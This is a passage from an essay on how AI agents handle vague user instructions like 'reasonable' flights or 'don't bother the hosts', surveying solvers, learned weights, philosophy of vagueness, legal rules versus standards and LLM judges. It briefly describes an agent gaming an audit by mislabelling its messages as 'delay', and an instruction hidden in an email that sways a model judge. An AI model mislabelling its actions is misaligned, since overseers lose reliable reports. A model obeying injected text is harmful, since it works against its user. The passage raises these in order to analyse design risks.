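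Their opening example shows how easy it is to miss a detail. Six jobs, J0 to J5, each need a time slot. Some must precede others, each has a preferred deadline, and ties should go to the lexicographically earliest schedule. Without a solver, GPT-5.5 broke a hard constraint by running J1 before J2. With one, it produced a schedule that misses only J1's deadline, which no schedule can meet. That schedule starts J0 in slot 4, but running J5, J0, J3, J4, J2 and J1 in slots 0 to 5 incurs the same penalty and starts J0 in slot 1. The published answer therefore minimises the penalty but doesn't follow the tie-breaking rule.

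Ordinary requests are much harder to translate than these puzzles. *To the Globe (TTG)* (2024) promised optimal itineraries "given correctly understood user requests", and reported that its language model correctly interpreted more than 90% of queries with up to six airline and four hotel constraints. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) retested an adapted version of TTG on requests from a Trip.com planning service. In a month's logs of more than 300,000 requests, only 22.4% of users had filled in a detailed list of constraints, while another 38.3% had written what they wanted in their own words. On a test set of these free-form requests, GPT-5.4 alone produced a plan that passed the basic format and accuracy checks 89% of the time. The rate was 13% for TTG and 2% for a solver-based method from the *ChinaTravel* benchmark, although both also used GPT-5.4.

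Qu and colleagues blame the systems for turning vague wishes into hard constraints. In two examples, the constraints were wrong even though the solver made no mistake. One user had a meeting all day and wanted to rest on Thursday, and the program searched for tourist attractions called "Meeting" and "Rest". Another wanted to spend the night on the train. The program required a departure after 23:00 or an arrival before 06:00, which excludes a train that leaves at 20:00 and arrives at 08:00 but allows a 40-minute train at 23:05.

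Leaving the wish out of the constraints has the opposite effect. *LLMAP* (2025) tested an SMT solver on routes with stops along the way. The solver tended to go straight to the destination, because skipping the stops broke no constraint. LLMAP instead has a language model estimate how much weight the user puts on each objective. In *LAPPI* (2025), a language model scores tourist sights against the user's preferences, a solver finds the best route, and the user can adjust the inputs and run it again. Both systems treat soft wishes as preferences rather than requirements, but the weights and scores are the language model's guesses.

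### Learning the weights from choices

The user's past choices can also supply weights. If she once paid €60 more to save two hours, an hour was worth at least €30 to her. If she then refused to pay €90 to save two hours, an hour was worth at most €45. D is the best of the five flights for any hourly value between €30 and €45.

Real choices are less consistent, so researchers usually treat them as evidence about a probability. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common choice for such data, the chance that the user picks flight *x* over flight *y* is

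P(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^((cost(*x*) − cost(*y*))/*s*)),

where the costs include her time and *s* measures how erratic she is. Take *s* to be €10. If an hour is worth €25 to her, she picks D over C with a probability of 73%. If it is worth €15, the probability is 27%. Seeing her choose D once should therefore make the agent raise the odds of €25 against €15 by a factor of about 2.7.

More data won't help if the cost formula has the wrong form. Suppose a user always picks C over B and D. With a constant hourly rate, the standard extension of this model to three options never gives C a probability above one-third, whatever the values of *r* and *s*. The agent would conclude that an hour is worth €20 to her and that she chooses at random. If the hourly rate rose with each additional hour, the agent could predict her choice almost perfectly.

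Qu and colleagues learned weights on a larger scale. They showed pairs of workable travel plans to 203 travel experts, collected 1,468 comparisons, each judged by three experts, and searched for the 13 weights that best reproduced the majority's choices. The resulting score matched the experts' choices 60.29% of the time, against 58.20% for a Bradley–Terry model with the same 13 inputs and 50% for guessing. Any two experts agreed 71.69% of the time, so a large part of the disagreement was about what makes a good trip. The weights also describe what travel experts prefer on average, which may not be what a particular traveller wants.

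Learned weights can still be safe to use if their influence is limited. Censi and colleagues suggest learning some details from data, such as how much room local drivers leave around an obstacle, while keeping the safety rules at the top of the rulebook, where data can't override them. An agent could likewise learn from the user's bookings what an hour is worth to her while the 8-hour limit stays a hard constraint, so that a wrong estimate couldn't put her on flight A.

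## Leaving the vague word to judgement, case by case

Limits and weights both apply to measured quantities, and so far the agent has judged journeys by travel time alone. Suppose it is about to book C when it reads that baggage handlers will strike on Thursday at the airport where the flight stops. C is still listed at 5 hours and €150, so it passes a 5-hour limit, and its score stays the same under any weighting of time and money. A human assistant would avoid it. The designer could add a condition about strikes, but the next problem might be a storm, or a summit that closes half the city.

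The sixth view is that the designer should leave the vague word as it is and let a person, or a program that can weigh reasons, judge each case when it comes up, with all its details available.

### Gaps that nobody has thought of

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that no definition of an everyday concept covers every possible case, and he called this open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact settles whether the word applies. In Waismann's first example, someone sees a cat in the next room, strokes it and hears it purr, but later it grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Speakers have never had to decide whether such a creature is a cat.

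Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because people use them inconsistently, and more accurate rules can fix that. "Gold" has open texture. Even though its definition by spectrum seemed exact, a substance might pass every chemical test for gold and also emit a new kind of radiation. Chemists could amend the definition to handle that case, but they couldn't rule out further surprises.

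Many philosophers make an exception for natural kinds such as gold, because they think science will discover where the boundaries are. That exception hardly applies to "bother". Shapiro and Roberts quote a more everyday example from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. The word "mother" caused little trouble until medicine made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, a second to carry the child and a third to raise it. Until then, people had relied on an assumption they had no reason to state.

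"At most 5 hours" therefore removes the vagueness of "reasonable" but can't remove its open texture. If an airline sells a "flight to Lisbon" that lands in Faro after 3 hours and finishes with a 2-hour coach ride, the trip still meets the limit.

Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. Someone can doubt whether the animal next door is really a cat, which is a question of knowledge, or whether a resurrected cat still counts as one, which is a question of meaning. Relative and absolute borderline cases differ in the same way. An agent may be able to find out whether a host has silenced her phone, but no further facts would settle whether a 3 a.m. message she reads at breakfast "bothers" her.

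### Vehicles in the park

The best-known legal example of this problem is a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, says that the rule plainly forbids cars but asks whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He concludes that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In these cases, deduction can show what follows if a toy car counts as a vehicle, but somebody has to take responsibility for deciding whether it does. In Hart's view, a sound decision rests on some idea of what the law ought to be.

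Hart also describes how a judge can avoid that responsibility. The judge thinks of an ordinary car, picks out three of its features (it travels on land, carries a person and moves under its own power) and treats them as the definition of "vehicle". The rule then bans an electric toy car and allows a bicycle, regardless of the park's purpose. A program could check all three features. Hart objects that the judge made a choice and ignored the alternatives, and anyone who writes "duration ≤ 5 hours" risks doing the same. He accepts one defence of this approach, that in criminal law it may be fairer to stick to the meaning that would first occur to an ordinary person, even if other values suffer somewhat.

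Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, calls Hart's remarks about the clear cases "almost offhand", but they provoked a reply from Lon Fuller. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, imagines citizens who want to put a truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck works perfectly, so it seems to belong to the core of "vehicle", yet it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concludes that people rely on a rule's purpose even in easy cases. They can exclude a noisy car without thinking because it would defeat the rule's purpose whether that was quiet or safety.

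His second example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off, sitting upright, while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. A sensor could establish which of them was asleep, but using that test to decide whom to fine would punish the wrong man, so an exact test can be too strict in one case and too loose in another.

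### A boundary that moves with the purpose

Delia Graff Fara's *Shifting Sands* (published as Graff, 2000) explains how people's purposes could affect whether even a plain adjective applies. On her theory, "expensive" means costing significantly more than some norm, such as what is typical or what the speaker expected. Whether a difference is significant depends on its size and on people's interests. If "unreasonable" works the same way, two extra hours may be significant on the day of a meeting but not at the start of a holiday.

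Graff illustrates this with a pot of coffee. A few grains fall off the scoop and she doesn't replace them, because the two amounts are "the same for present purposes", meaning that telling them apart would be more trouble than it was worth. That trouble arises only while she could still choose either amount. If she wanted to tip a finely calibrated balance with the grains, one grain could matter.

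The resulting solution to the sorites paradox resembles the contextualist one. Comparing journeys of 300 and 301 minutes makes them the same for present purposes. Each step of the paradox is therefore true while someone considers it, although the general premise is false.

The theory also gives an agent a reason not to keep a limit for long. If the meeting moves to Friday, the stored "at most 5 hours" no longer reflects what the user wants. An agent that stored the limit's purpose with it could at least notice that the limit was out of date.

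Graff mostly sets aside the question of whose interests count, which she calls delicate, but "Don't bother the hosts" makes it unavoidable. The user may want to seem undemanding, while the hosts want a quiet morning but would also want to know if the user wasn't coming. Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, criticises Graff's theory and describes it as keeping the content of a vague word fixed while the truth of a sentence varies with the time of evaluation. The same message could then be a bother at 10:00 and not at 10:05. That suits someone who judges each message afresh, but it is awkward for an auditor, who would need a record of what everyone wanted at the time.

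### Exceptions to the exceptions

"Never message the hosts" is easy to check, but it soon goes wrong. Let the hosts be the people holding the meeting. On Thursday morning the airline cancels C, and the next flight lands at 17:00. The agent obeys the rule and says nothing while four people sit waiting in a meeting room. The user adds an exception, and then another each time something goes wrong:

1. Unless she will miss the meeting. (On her next trip she is 50 minutes late for a one-hour meeting.)
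2. Or will be more than 15 minutes late. (The airline announces a delay at 3 a.m., and the agent wakes a host.)
3. But not between 22:00 and 07:00. (A host leaves home at 05:00 to collect her from an airport where she won't be.)
4. Unless a host would act on the news before 07:00. (The airline revises the delay six times in an hour, and the agent sends six messages.)
5. And only one message per delay. (The first message gave the wrong time, and the agent may not correct it.)
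6. Except for corrections. (The user has already phoned the host, who now hears it all again.)

Every amendment is sensible, but the list is still unfinished, for two reasons. First, an exception is itself a rule, so it can have exceptions too. The fourth amendment fixes the third, which fixed the second. Second, the word has open texture, so new cases can arise that nobody foresaw. Someone can add an exception for a host who asks the agent a question, or who wants all travel news to go to her assistant, but only after thinking of that case.

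The computer scientist John McCarthy gave the name "qualification problem" to a closely related difficulty, which is that nobody can list everything that might stop an ordinary action from working. His method of circumscription lets a program assume that nothing is abnormal beyond what its information implies. An agent could then stay silent by default and speak only when something abnormal happens, but somebody would still have to write down which events count as abnormal. The user could end her list with the catch-all "unless it is really necessary", but this puts a vague word back into the rule.

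Two simpler rules are to allow at most one message per trip, or to allow messages only for listed reasons, which here are cancellations, delays of over 15 minutes and replies to a host's question. The last column shows what a sensible human assistant would probably do.

| Situation | Cap of one message | List of reasons | Sensible assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airline cancels the flight | allows a message | allows a message | sends one |
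| The airline revises a long delay six times | allows one message | allows six | sends one or two |
| The agent would like restaurant tips | allows a message | forbids it | sends nothing |
| A host asks a question after the agent has sent its one message | forbids a reply | allows it | replies |
| The news reports a fire at the venue | allows a message | forbids it | sends one |

The cap guarantees that the hosts get at most one unwanted message, but it doesn't control the subject, while the list controls the subject but not the number of messages. The assistant does better than both, but only because the table assumes good judgement, which no designer can guarantee. A designer could combine judgement with a looser cap of three messages. This would permit everything the assistant does in the table and limit an assistant with poor judgement to three messages, without requiring a definition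 of "bother".

### Deciding now or deciding later

Lawmakers face the same choice between an exact rule and a word that someone interprets later. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) analyses this choice in economic terms. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed, a court decides afterwards, when it applies the law. Rules usually cost more to make, but standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the courts. People are also more likely to comply with a rule because it costs them less to find out what it requires.

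Much therefore depends on how often the question comes up. If a rule costs *F* to work out and *r* to apply each time, and a standard costs *s* each time, the rule is cheaper after more than

*F* / (*s* − *r*)

uses. Suppose the user needs an hour to write a good rule about messages, which a program then applies for nothing, or two minutes to judge each message herself. The rule pays for itself after 30 messages. Mistakes can be added to the running costs. If the rule is wrong about 10% of messages and her own judgement about 2%, and each mistake takes 15 minutes to put right, the rule costs 1.5 minutes per message and her judgement costs 2.3. The rule now needs 75 messages to pay for itself. A conference office might send that many in a week, but someone who flies to Lisbon twice a year should probably not bother with the rule.

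Language models change this calculation because they can judge messages using almost none of the user's time. If a model is wrong about 4% of them, the user loses an average of 0.6 minutes per message, and the rule never saves time overall, however many messages there are. This conclusion depends on the 4% error rate, though, and the model only predicts what the user would say, whereas her own judgement was authoritative.

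Kaplow also distinguishes when a decision is made from how detailed it is. A rule can be as detailed as its author likes, and a court can apply a standard crudely, despite the reputation rules have for catching the wrong cases. Many of the mistakes under the one-message cap come from its simplicity. A longer rule would lead to fewer mistakes, but there would still be some because of open texture.

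### Separating the two parts by machine

A policy can combine parts that are exact with parts that need judgement. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm that checks as much of a policy as it can and leaves the rest to people. The paper applies it to the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, a US law that restricts how hospitals and others pass on health information.

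Their logic has two kinds of basic condition. A program can decide an objective condition, such as whether the recipient is the patient's doctor, from records or by computation. A subjective condition requires a person's judgement. For example, a hospital may send information to the police if it believes that a death was suspicious, and a program can't determine from a log what the hospital believes.

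The algorithm, called *reduce*, takes a log and a policy. It marks each basic condition as true, false or unknown and returns a smaller policy containing only what it could not settle. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital may send health information only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has already consented. Suppose the log shows a message to the patient's doctor, labelled "surgery", with no consent. The program settles everything except whether surgery is a kind of treatment, so a person has to answer only that question. If the log shows consent, nobody has to answer anything. If it shows neither consent nor the patient's doctor as recipient, the program reports a violation without needing a person's judgement.

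Garg and colleagues proved that the algorithm always stops, although the clauses refer to an infinite set of possible messages. They restricted the form of the clauses so that only a finite number of messages can matter. They also proved that, however the log grows, it satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the smaller one. The smaller policy contains only conditions that can't be decided from the log.

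Another of their examples combines an exact condition with a vague one, much like the flight request. An organisation must answer a person's request for her own information "at the earliest feasible time", and within 30 days. If a complete log shows no message to her within the 30 days, the program can report a violation. If the organisation replied on day 12, a person still has to judge whether an earlier reply was feasible and whether the message contained what she asked for.

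The Privacy Rule has 84 clauses about passing on information. Garg and colleagues estimated that a program could settle every basic condition in 17 of them, at least 80% of the conditions in another 24, and less than 80% in the other 43. These percentages don't reflect how long each condition takes to check, and one remaining question about what was feasible may take longer than all the rest. The conference version, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), tested the algorithm on simulated logs and found it fast enough for practical use, but didn't measure how well people answered the remaining questions.

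The objective conditions also depend on the sender honestly labelling each message with its purpose and contents, and the authors acknowledge that the labels for contents may be inaccurate. An agent that filled in its own "reason for message" field could pass the check by writing "delay" every time.

The same method can be applied to messages to the hosts. Suppose the policy is that every message must either have the user's approval or be both necessary and sent between 07:00 and 22:00. The algorithm clears an approved message and flags an unapproved one sent at 3 a.m. For an unapproved message sent at 10:15, it returns only the question of whether the message was necessary. Garg and colleagues designed their method for audits after the event, when a message may already have woken a host. But an agent could run the same check on a draft and send it to a judge only when a question remains.

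### Language models as judges

In 2011 a person had to answer the remaining questions. Language models can now read a draft and give an opinion on whether it is necessary or polite, so developers have started to divide the work between code and a model. VerIF, a method that Hao Peng and colleagues published in 2025, does this to train models to follow instructions. If the instruction is to write a polite email under 80 words, code counts the words and a reasoning model judges the politeness. The training data contains about 22,000 instructions with checks of these two kinds.

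Such a system is only as good as its judge, so researchers compare models' verdicts with people's. In a 2023 experiment, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 which of two chatbot answers was better. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, while the people agreed with one another 81% of the time. In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, a model checks medical answers against criteria written by doctors. OpenAI found that the model agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another.

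These results support using models for the remainder, but less strongly than they seem to. Two people disagree about a fifth of the time, so matching an average person is a modest achievement. The raters were also strangers to whoever wrote the request, so a model that predicts their verdicts well may still misjudge what a particular user, writing to hosts she has known for years, would call a bother.

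Anthropic relies on judgement more generally. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models. The previous version was a list of separate principles, while the new one mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic's reasons are close to Kaplow's. It accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate, but argues that they don't cover every situation. It therefore prefers rules where a mistake would be severe enough to make predictability essential. The constitution is a design decision by a company with much at stake, so it shows that a leading developer takes this view seriously, but it isn't evidence that the resulting judgement is good.

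### Unpredictable, hard to audit and open to bias

The user can work out in advance what an agent with a one-message cap will do, but if the agent uses judgement, she may find out only afterwards. Supporters of judgement can reply that the cap makes the wrong thing predictable, since she wanted to know whether the hosts would be bothered, and she can't learn that from the number of messages. This reply is fair for a single user, but weaker when other people rely on the rule. If she has promised the hosts at most one message, they can hold her to it, which would be hard with a promise not to bother them.

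Judgement is also harder to audit, because two competent auditors may disagree about whether a message was necessary. An agent can at least record each question, the verdict and the reason given, although a language model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. Past verdicts can become rules. *Automating Audit with Policy Inference* (Bichhawat, Fredrikson and Yang, 2021) describes a system that proposes pieces of policy based on entries in a log. When an auditor approves a piece, the system applies it to later entries automatically. The paper proves that, for one broad class of policies, this process eventually finds all the rules and makes manual auditing unnecessary.

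Their proof assumes that a complete set of rules exists and can be stated using attributes the system records. If Waismann is right, no such set exists for "don't bother the hosts". The method could still handle routine cases, such as cancellations, and leave new ones to the user.

Bias is the best-documented weakness of model judges. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of similar answers and then swapped their order, it kept the same verdict only 65% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, but the experiment shows that a judge can agree well with people overall and still be swayed by something irrelevant. Their remedy was to ask in both orders and declare a winner only if the verdicts matched. An agent that judges its own drafts has another source of bias, because it has already found a reason to write. A separate judge that sees the facts and the draft, but not the agent's case for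 sending it, should be less affected. Exact rules can be biased too. A ban on messages before 07:00 is little help to a host who works nights, but anyone who reads the ban can see this.

Outsiders can also influence a judge through what it reads. If somebody hides a claim in an email that the hosts welcome hourly updates, a language model acting as the judge may approve twenty messages. The claim can't affect code that only counts messages and stops at three, because that code doesn't process the email's text.

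## How the theories fare on borderline cases

A user who is asked whether flight C is reasonable might answer, "Well, it's reasonable and it isn't." If an agent passed this to a solver as two hard constraints, no flight would satisfy both. Yet people often talk this way about borderline cases, and the theories of vagueness differ on whether such a sentence can be true.

### Tall and not tall

Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University a picture of five men in a police line-up, who appeared to be between 5′4″ and 6′6″ tall. The students read four sentences about each man, in random order, and marked each sentence "true", "false" or "can't tell". They disagreed most about man number 2, at 5′11″ (about 180 cm).

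| Sentence | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| #2 is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| #2 is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| #2 is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| #2 is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

Of the 34 students who accepted "tall and not tall", 11 had marked both "tall" and "not tall" false. Twenty-two students accepted both "tall and not tall" and "neither tall nor not tall".

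These answers are awkward for epistemicists, who would expect almost no one to accept the contradiction and many people to choose "can't tell". Their usual defence is that people would rather withhold a word than misapply it. Bonini, Williamson and colleagues used this idea in 1999 to explain a survey of Italian students. On average, one group gave 178 cm as the lowest height at which it is true that a man is tall, and another gave 167 cm as the greatest height at which it is false. Alxatib and Pelletier reply that people this cautious should also have marked "tall and not tall" false.

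Supervaluationism fits the responses to the first two sentences in the table well. A borderline man is tall on some sharpenings and not tall on others, so a student can reject both descriptions. Far more students called "tall" false than called "not tall" true. But the last two sentences are false on every sharpening, and about half the students accepted them.

Subvaluationists, who count a sentence as true if at least one sharpening makes it true, have the opposite problem. On their view, "he is tall" and "he is not tall" are both true of a borderline man. But only 3.9% of the students agreed with both. The contradiction "he is tall and not tall" is still false on this view, because no single sharpening makes it true.

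Alxatib and Pelletier combine the two views by suggesting that listeners give a vague word its strongest meaning unless that would make the sentence trivially false. "He is tall" then means that he is tall on every sharpening. "Tall and not tall" would be trivially false on that reading, so listeners understand it as "tall on some sharpenings and not on others", which fairly describes a borderline case.

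The percentages for heights won't apply to travel times, but an agent that questions its user could use the difference between the first two rows. If the user answers "no" to "Is a 5-hour journey reasonable?", she may mean only that it isn't clearly reasonable, so the agent shouldn't yet rule out every 5-hour flight. If she says the journey both is and isn't reasonable, the agent should record a borderline case instead of an error.

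### Near and not near

Degree theorists seem to do better, because under the minimum rule a contradiction can be up to half true. In *Contradictions at the borders*, Ripley (2011) tested this with 149 students at the University of North Carolina. They saw seven pairs of a circle and a square, far apart in the first pair and touching in the last. Each student rated one sentence for all seven pairs, from 1 ("disagree") to 7 ("agree"). One group rated "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", another rated "The circle both is and isn't near the square", and two more groups rated "neither … nor" versions.

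Average agreement peaked at 4.1, almost exactly the midpoint, as the minimum rule would suggest. But the students disagreed about which pair was the most borderline, so averaging lowered the peak. The mean of each student's highest rating was 5.3, and the most common highest rating was 7. About half the students (76) gave ratings that rose and then fell, while 14 gave every pair a 1, as someone who rejects all contradictions would.

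Ripley included the shorter sentence, which contains "near" only once, to test whether the students took "near" in one sense in the first half of the longer sentence and in another sense in the second. If "near" changed its meaning as "you" does when a speaker turns to someone else, the shorter sentence should have been less acceptable, but the students agreed with it just as much. Ripley thinks two explanations remain plausible. The first is that the standard for "near" may shift while someone evaluates a sentence, even though the word keeps its meaning. The second is that some contradictions may be true, a view called dialetheism, which Ripley defends elsewhere.

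A degree theorist could say that a rating of 7 sometimes expresses agreement with a half-truth. Ripley allows this but asks what kind of scale would then detect degrees. Another reply is that people can know what "near" means without being able to judge such odd sentences, so their answers are weak evidence of what the word means. That may be right, but degree theorists who give this reply can't also use the students' partial agreement as evidence for their theory.

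Sauerland (2011), in *Vagueness in Language*, challenged the assumption that the truth of an "and" sentence depends only on how true its parts are. He took two borderline sentences, A and B, which people rated 45 and 42 out of 100. On that assumption, "A and not A" should score about the same as "B and not A", but people rated the first 43 and the second 26. Bob van Tiel, writing in Snippets' *Special issue in honor of Uli Sauerland* (2019), pointed out that "A and not B" also scored 43, as the minimum rule predicts, so the 26 is hard to explain on any theory.

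Van Tiel then asked 288 people about circles that varied in size and redness. The minimum rule's predictions correlated well with their answers to sentences such as "The circle is big and not red" (0.81), but poorly with their answers to "The circle is big and not big" (0.24). Sauerland's conclusion therefore holds up better than his original evidence. With Alxatib and Peter Pagin, he later proposed a theory close to fuzzy logic in which the degree of truth of an "and" sentence no longer depends only on the degrees of its parts (Alxatib and colleagues, 2012).

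For sentences that aren't contradictions, newer evidence also favours the minimum. In *An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences*, Cremers and Kalvelyte (2024) asked 295 online participants to show with sliders how well a word such as "tall" applied to each of eight individuals, and then to rate sentences such as "All of the students are tall". For borderline sentences, the minimum of each participant's slider ratings predicted their sentence ratings better than the product or Łukasiewicz's rule. For some kinds of sentence, the other two did worse than always guessing 0.5.

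This doesn't settle whether truth comes in degrees, because Cremers and Kalvelyte prove that, for the sentences they tested, the minimum rule gives the same numbers as a probabilistic version of epistemicism with one unknown cut-off. In the flight example, "B and C are both reasonable" gets 0.25 by the minimum rule, and it is true for limits from 7 to 8 hours, which are a quarter of the acceptable range. The two approaches give different numbers for "C is reasonable and not reasonable", which gets 0.25 by the minimum rule but 0 by the probabilistic one, because no limit makes it true.

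So if a user wants every leg of a journey to be reasonable, an agent has some justification for scoring the trip by its worst leg. But a rule that matches how people talk can still lead to a bad choice, as the minimum rule did when D cost only €151. Epistemicism predicts the students' answers poorly, but treating the limit as an unknown number gave the agent a sensible way to weigh a fare against the risk that the journey would be too long.

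### Strict and tolerant truth

*Tolerant, Classical, Strict* (Cobreros, Égré and colleagues, 2012) develops a logic that accepts borderline contradictions without making every contradiction true. The logic starts from an ordinary cut-off and treats cases as similar if they differ too little to matter. For example, the cut-off for a "reasonable" journey might be 6 hours, and journeys might count as similar if they differ by at most 10 minutes.

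- A journey is strictly reasonable if every similar journey meets the cut-off, so it can take up to 5 hours 50.
- It is tolerantly reasonable if at least one similar journey meets the cut-off, so it can take up to 6 hours 10.
- "Not reasonable" is tolerantly true of a journey that isn't strictly reasonable, and strictly true of one that isn't even tolerantly reasonable.

A journey of 6 hours is therefore both tolerantly reasonable and tolerantly not reasonable, as is every journey longer than 5 hours 50 minutes and no longer than 6 hours 10 minutes. "Reasonable and not reasonable" is tolerantly true of these journeys but not strictly true of any journey.

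This logic fits well with the answers of the 11 students who accepted "tall and not tall" but rejected both halves. They could have read each half strictly and the whole sentence tolerantly, since the whole can't be true on a strict reading. Another 19 of the 34 students who accepted the whole sentence marked one half true and the other false, which a strict reading of the halves doesn't explain.

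The logic also keeps the principle behind the sorites paradox. "If a journey of *n* minutes is reasonable, so is one of *n* + 1 minutes" is tolerantly true for every *n*. It would fail only if the shorter journey were strictly reasonable and the longer one not even tolerantly so, and a single minute never makes that much difference. The paradox doesn't follow, because an argument needs strictly true premises but guarantees only a tolerantly true conclusion, which may be too weak to be a premise in the next step.

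A designer can use this rule for exceptions. An agent should always measure leeway from the original limit. If the limit is 6 hours with 10 minutes of leeway, the agent may book a journey of 6 hours 10 minutes, but it should not treat that as the new limit and book one of 6 hours 20 minutes next time.

In *Tolerance and degrees of truth* (Cobreros, Égré and colleagues, 2022), the same four logicians argue that three truth values can serve the same logical purpose as Smith's infinitely many. Smith had objected that no middle value can be very close to both truth and falsity, so at some point one minute would make too big a difference. They reply that if the middle value means people may answer either way, nobody has to change their answer at the edge of the middle zone. Three labels would be enough for an agent that only needs to know whether a flight is clearly acceptable, but B and C would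 both get the middle label, so the labels would not show that C is more reasonable than B.

Strict and tolerant truth still need an exact similarity relation, in which a 10-minute difference counts as similar and an 11-minute difference does not. Cobreros and colleagues acknowledge in their 2012 paper that they account only for first-order vagueness, not vagueness about where the borderline cases begin and end.

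### Where the borderline cases begin

Higher-order vagueness is vagueness about which cases are borderline. Suppose limits below 5 hours are neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable as readings of "reasonable". If they are acceptable, C is a borderline case, because some acceptable limits exclude it. If they aren't, C is reasonable on every acceptable limit. So whether C is a borderline case is itself a borderline question.

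The expected costs below show how much this matters when the ends of the 4-to-8-hour range move. They use the earlier €100 penalty and treat all limits in the range as equally likely. For the minimum rule, the degree to which "reasonable" applies falls in a straight line across the range, and the slope for "cheap" stays the same.

| Acceptable limits | Possible winners | Lowest expected cost | Best by the minimum rule |
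|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 hours | B, C, D | C | C |
| 5 to 8 hours | B, C | C | C |
| 4 to 6 hours | C, D | D | D |
| 4 to 10 hours | B, C, D | B | C |

A and E lose in every row. Moving the start of the range by one minute can change the list of possible winners. If the range starts at 4 hours 59 minutes, D could still be the right flight, but if it starts at 5 hours, C always beats D. The expected-cost calculation is less sensitive to the range. With the lower end at 4 hours, it selects C for any upper end between 6.5 and 9 hours.

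Keefe treats "acceptable" as vague, so the language in which she states her theory is vague too. The words that describe which limits count as acceptable may then need the same treatment, and so on without end. Bonini and colleagues find it implausible that people have so many vague boundaries in mind, and add that nobody is aware of a sharp line where the series could stop. Alxatib and Pelletier reply that nobody is aware of the epistemicists' hidden line either. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, questions whether the series exists. He agrees that adding a word for borderline cases wouldn't make language precise, but doubts that this implies an endless hierarchy of borderline kinds. Whoever is right, a program can't run on a vague definition of "acceptable", so its designer still has to enter two numbers.

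Degree theorists have the same difficulty saying where degree 1 ends. *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (2013) traces the objection that fuzzy logic imposes artificial precision to the philosopher Susan Haack, who raised it in 1979. Nothing in the meaning of "reasonable" makes C reasonable to degree 0.75 rather than 0.74. Smith responds with the theory of fuzzy plurivaluationism, on which a vague word has many acceptable membership functions and no fact makes any one of them the correct one.

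For example, let the slope for "reasonable" start between 3.5 and 4.5 hours and end between 7.5 and 8.5. C's degree then lies between 0.625 and 0.875, and B's between 0.125 and 0.375. C is more reasonable than B on every function, and the minimum rule always selects C. Under the product rule and Łukasiewicz's rule, the choice between C and D depends on the function, so the agent shouldn't rely on either rule to choose between them. The set of functions also has boundaries, and nobody can say exactly where they lie.

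Some logicians accept such edges as part of a useful idealisation. On this view, some features of a model of a vague word correspond to how people use the word, and others only make the mathematics work. The downward slope of "reasonable" reflects usage, while the corner at exactly 4 hours is there for the mathematics. *Higher Order Vagueness*, a doctoral thesis, goes further and argues that vague terms have no correct semantics. A designer who agrees can stop looking for the true range and check which bookings depend on the range chosen. The agent can safely reject flight A, because no moderate change to the range would make a 14-hour journey acceptable. It has no such grounds for telling the user that flight D is ruled out, since that depends on whether the acceptable limits start at 4 hours 59 minutes or at 5 hours.

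## Do people and language models read vague words alike?

Most of the methods so far need numbers for a limit, a probability, a range or a slope. The flight example uses assumed values, but a real agent has to get them from people, or from a language model trained on what people have written. How good a model's numbers are depends on whether they should match the average speaker or the one user whose money the agent is spending.

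### Between the average and the ideal

"Reasonable" is unusually well studied for a vague word, because so many legal standards depend on it. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, asked Americans to put numbers on it. In the largest of three experiments, 217 people considered thirteen quantities that might matter in court, such as how many weeks a defendant waits for a criminal trial. Some of them estimated the average quantity, some the ideal one and the rest the reasonable one. Two smaller experiments, with 48 and 59 people, covered twenty everyday quantities. These are some of the mean answers:

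| Quantity | Average | Reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Weeks to return a product | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Hours of television a day | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Hours' notice before a landlord enters | 28 | 32 | 35 |
| Extra costs on a $10,000 building project | $2,500 | $1,700 | $1,300 |

The reasonable quantity fell between the average and the ideal for 85% to 90% of the items, while Tobia expected about a third by chance. Tobia concludes that "reasonable" is a hybrid of what people do and what they ought to do, but the mixture varies. When people judged the thirteen legal quantities without any explanation of how juries use the word, the ideal alone predicted their answers almost as well as the ideal and the average together.

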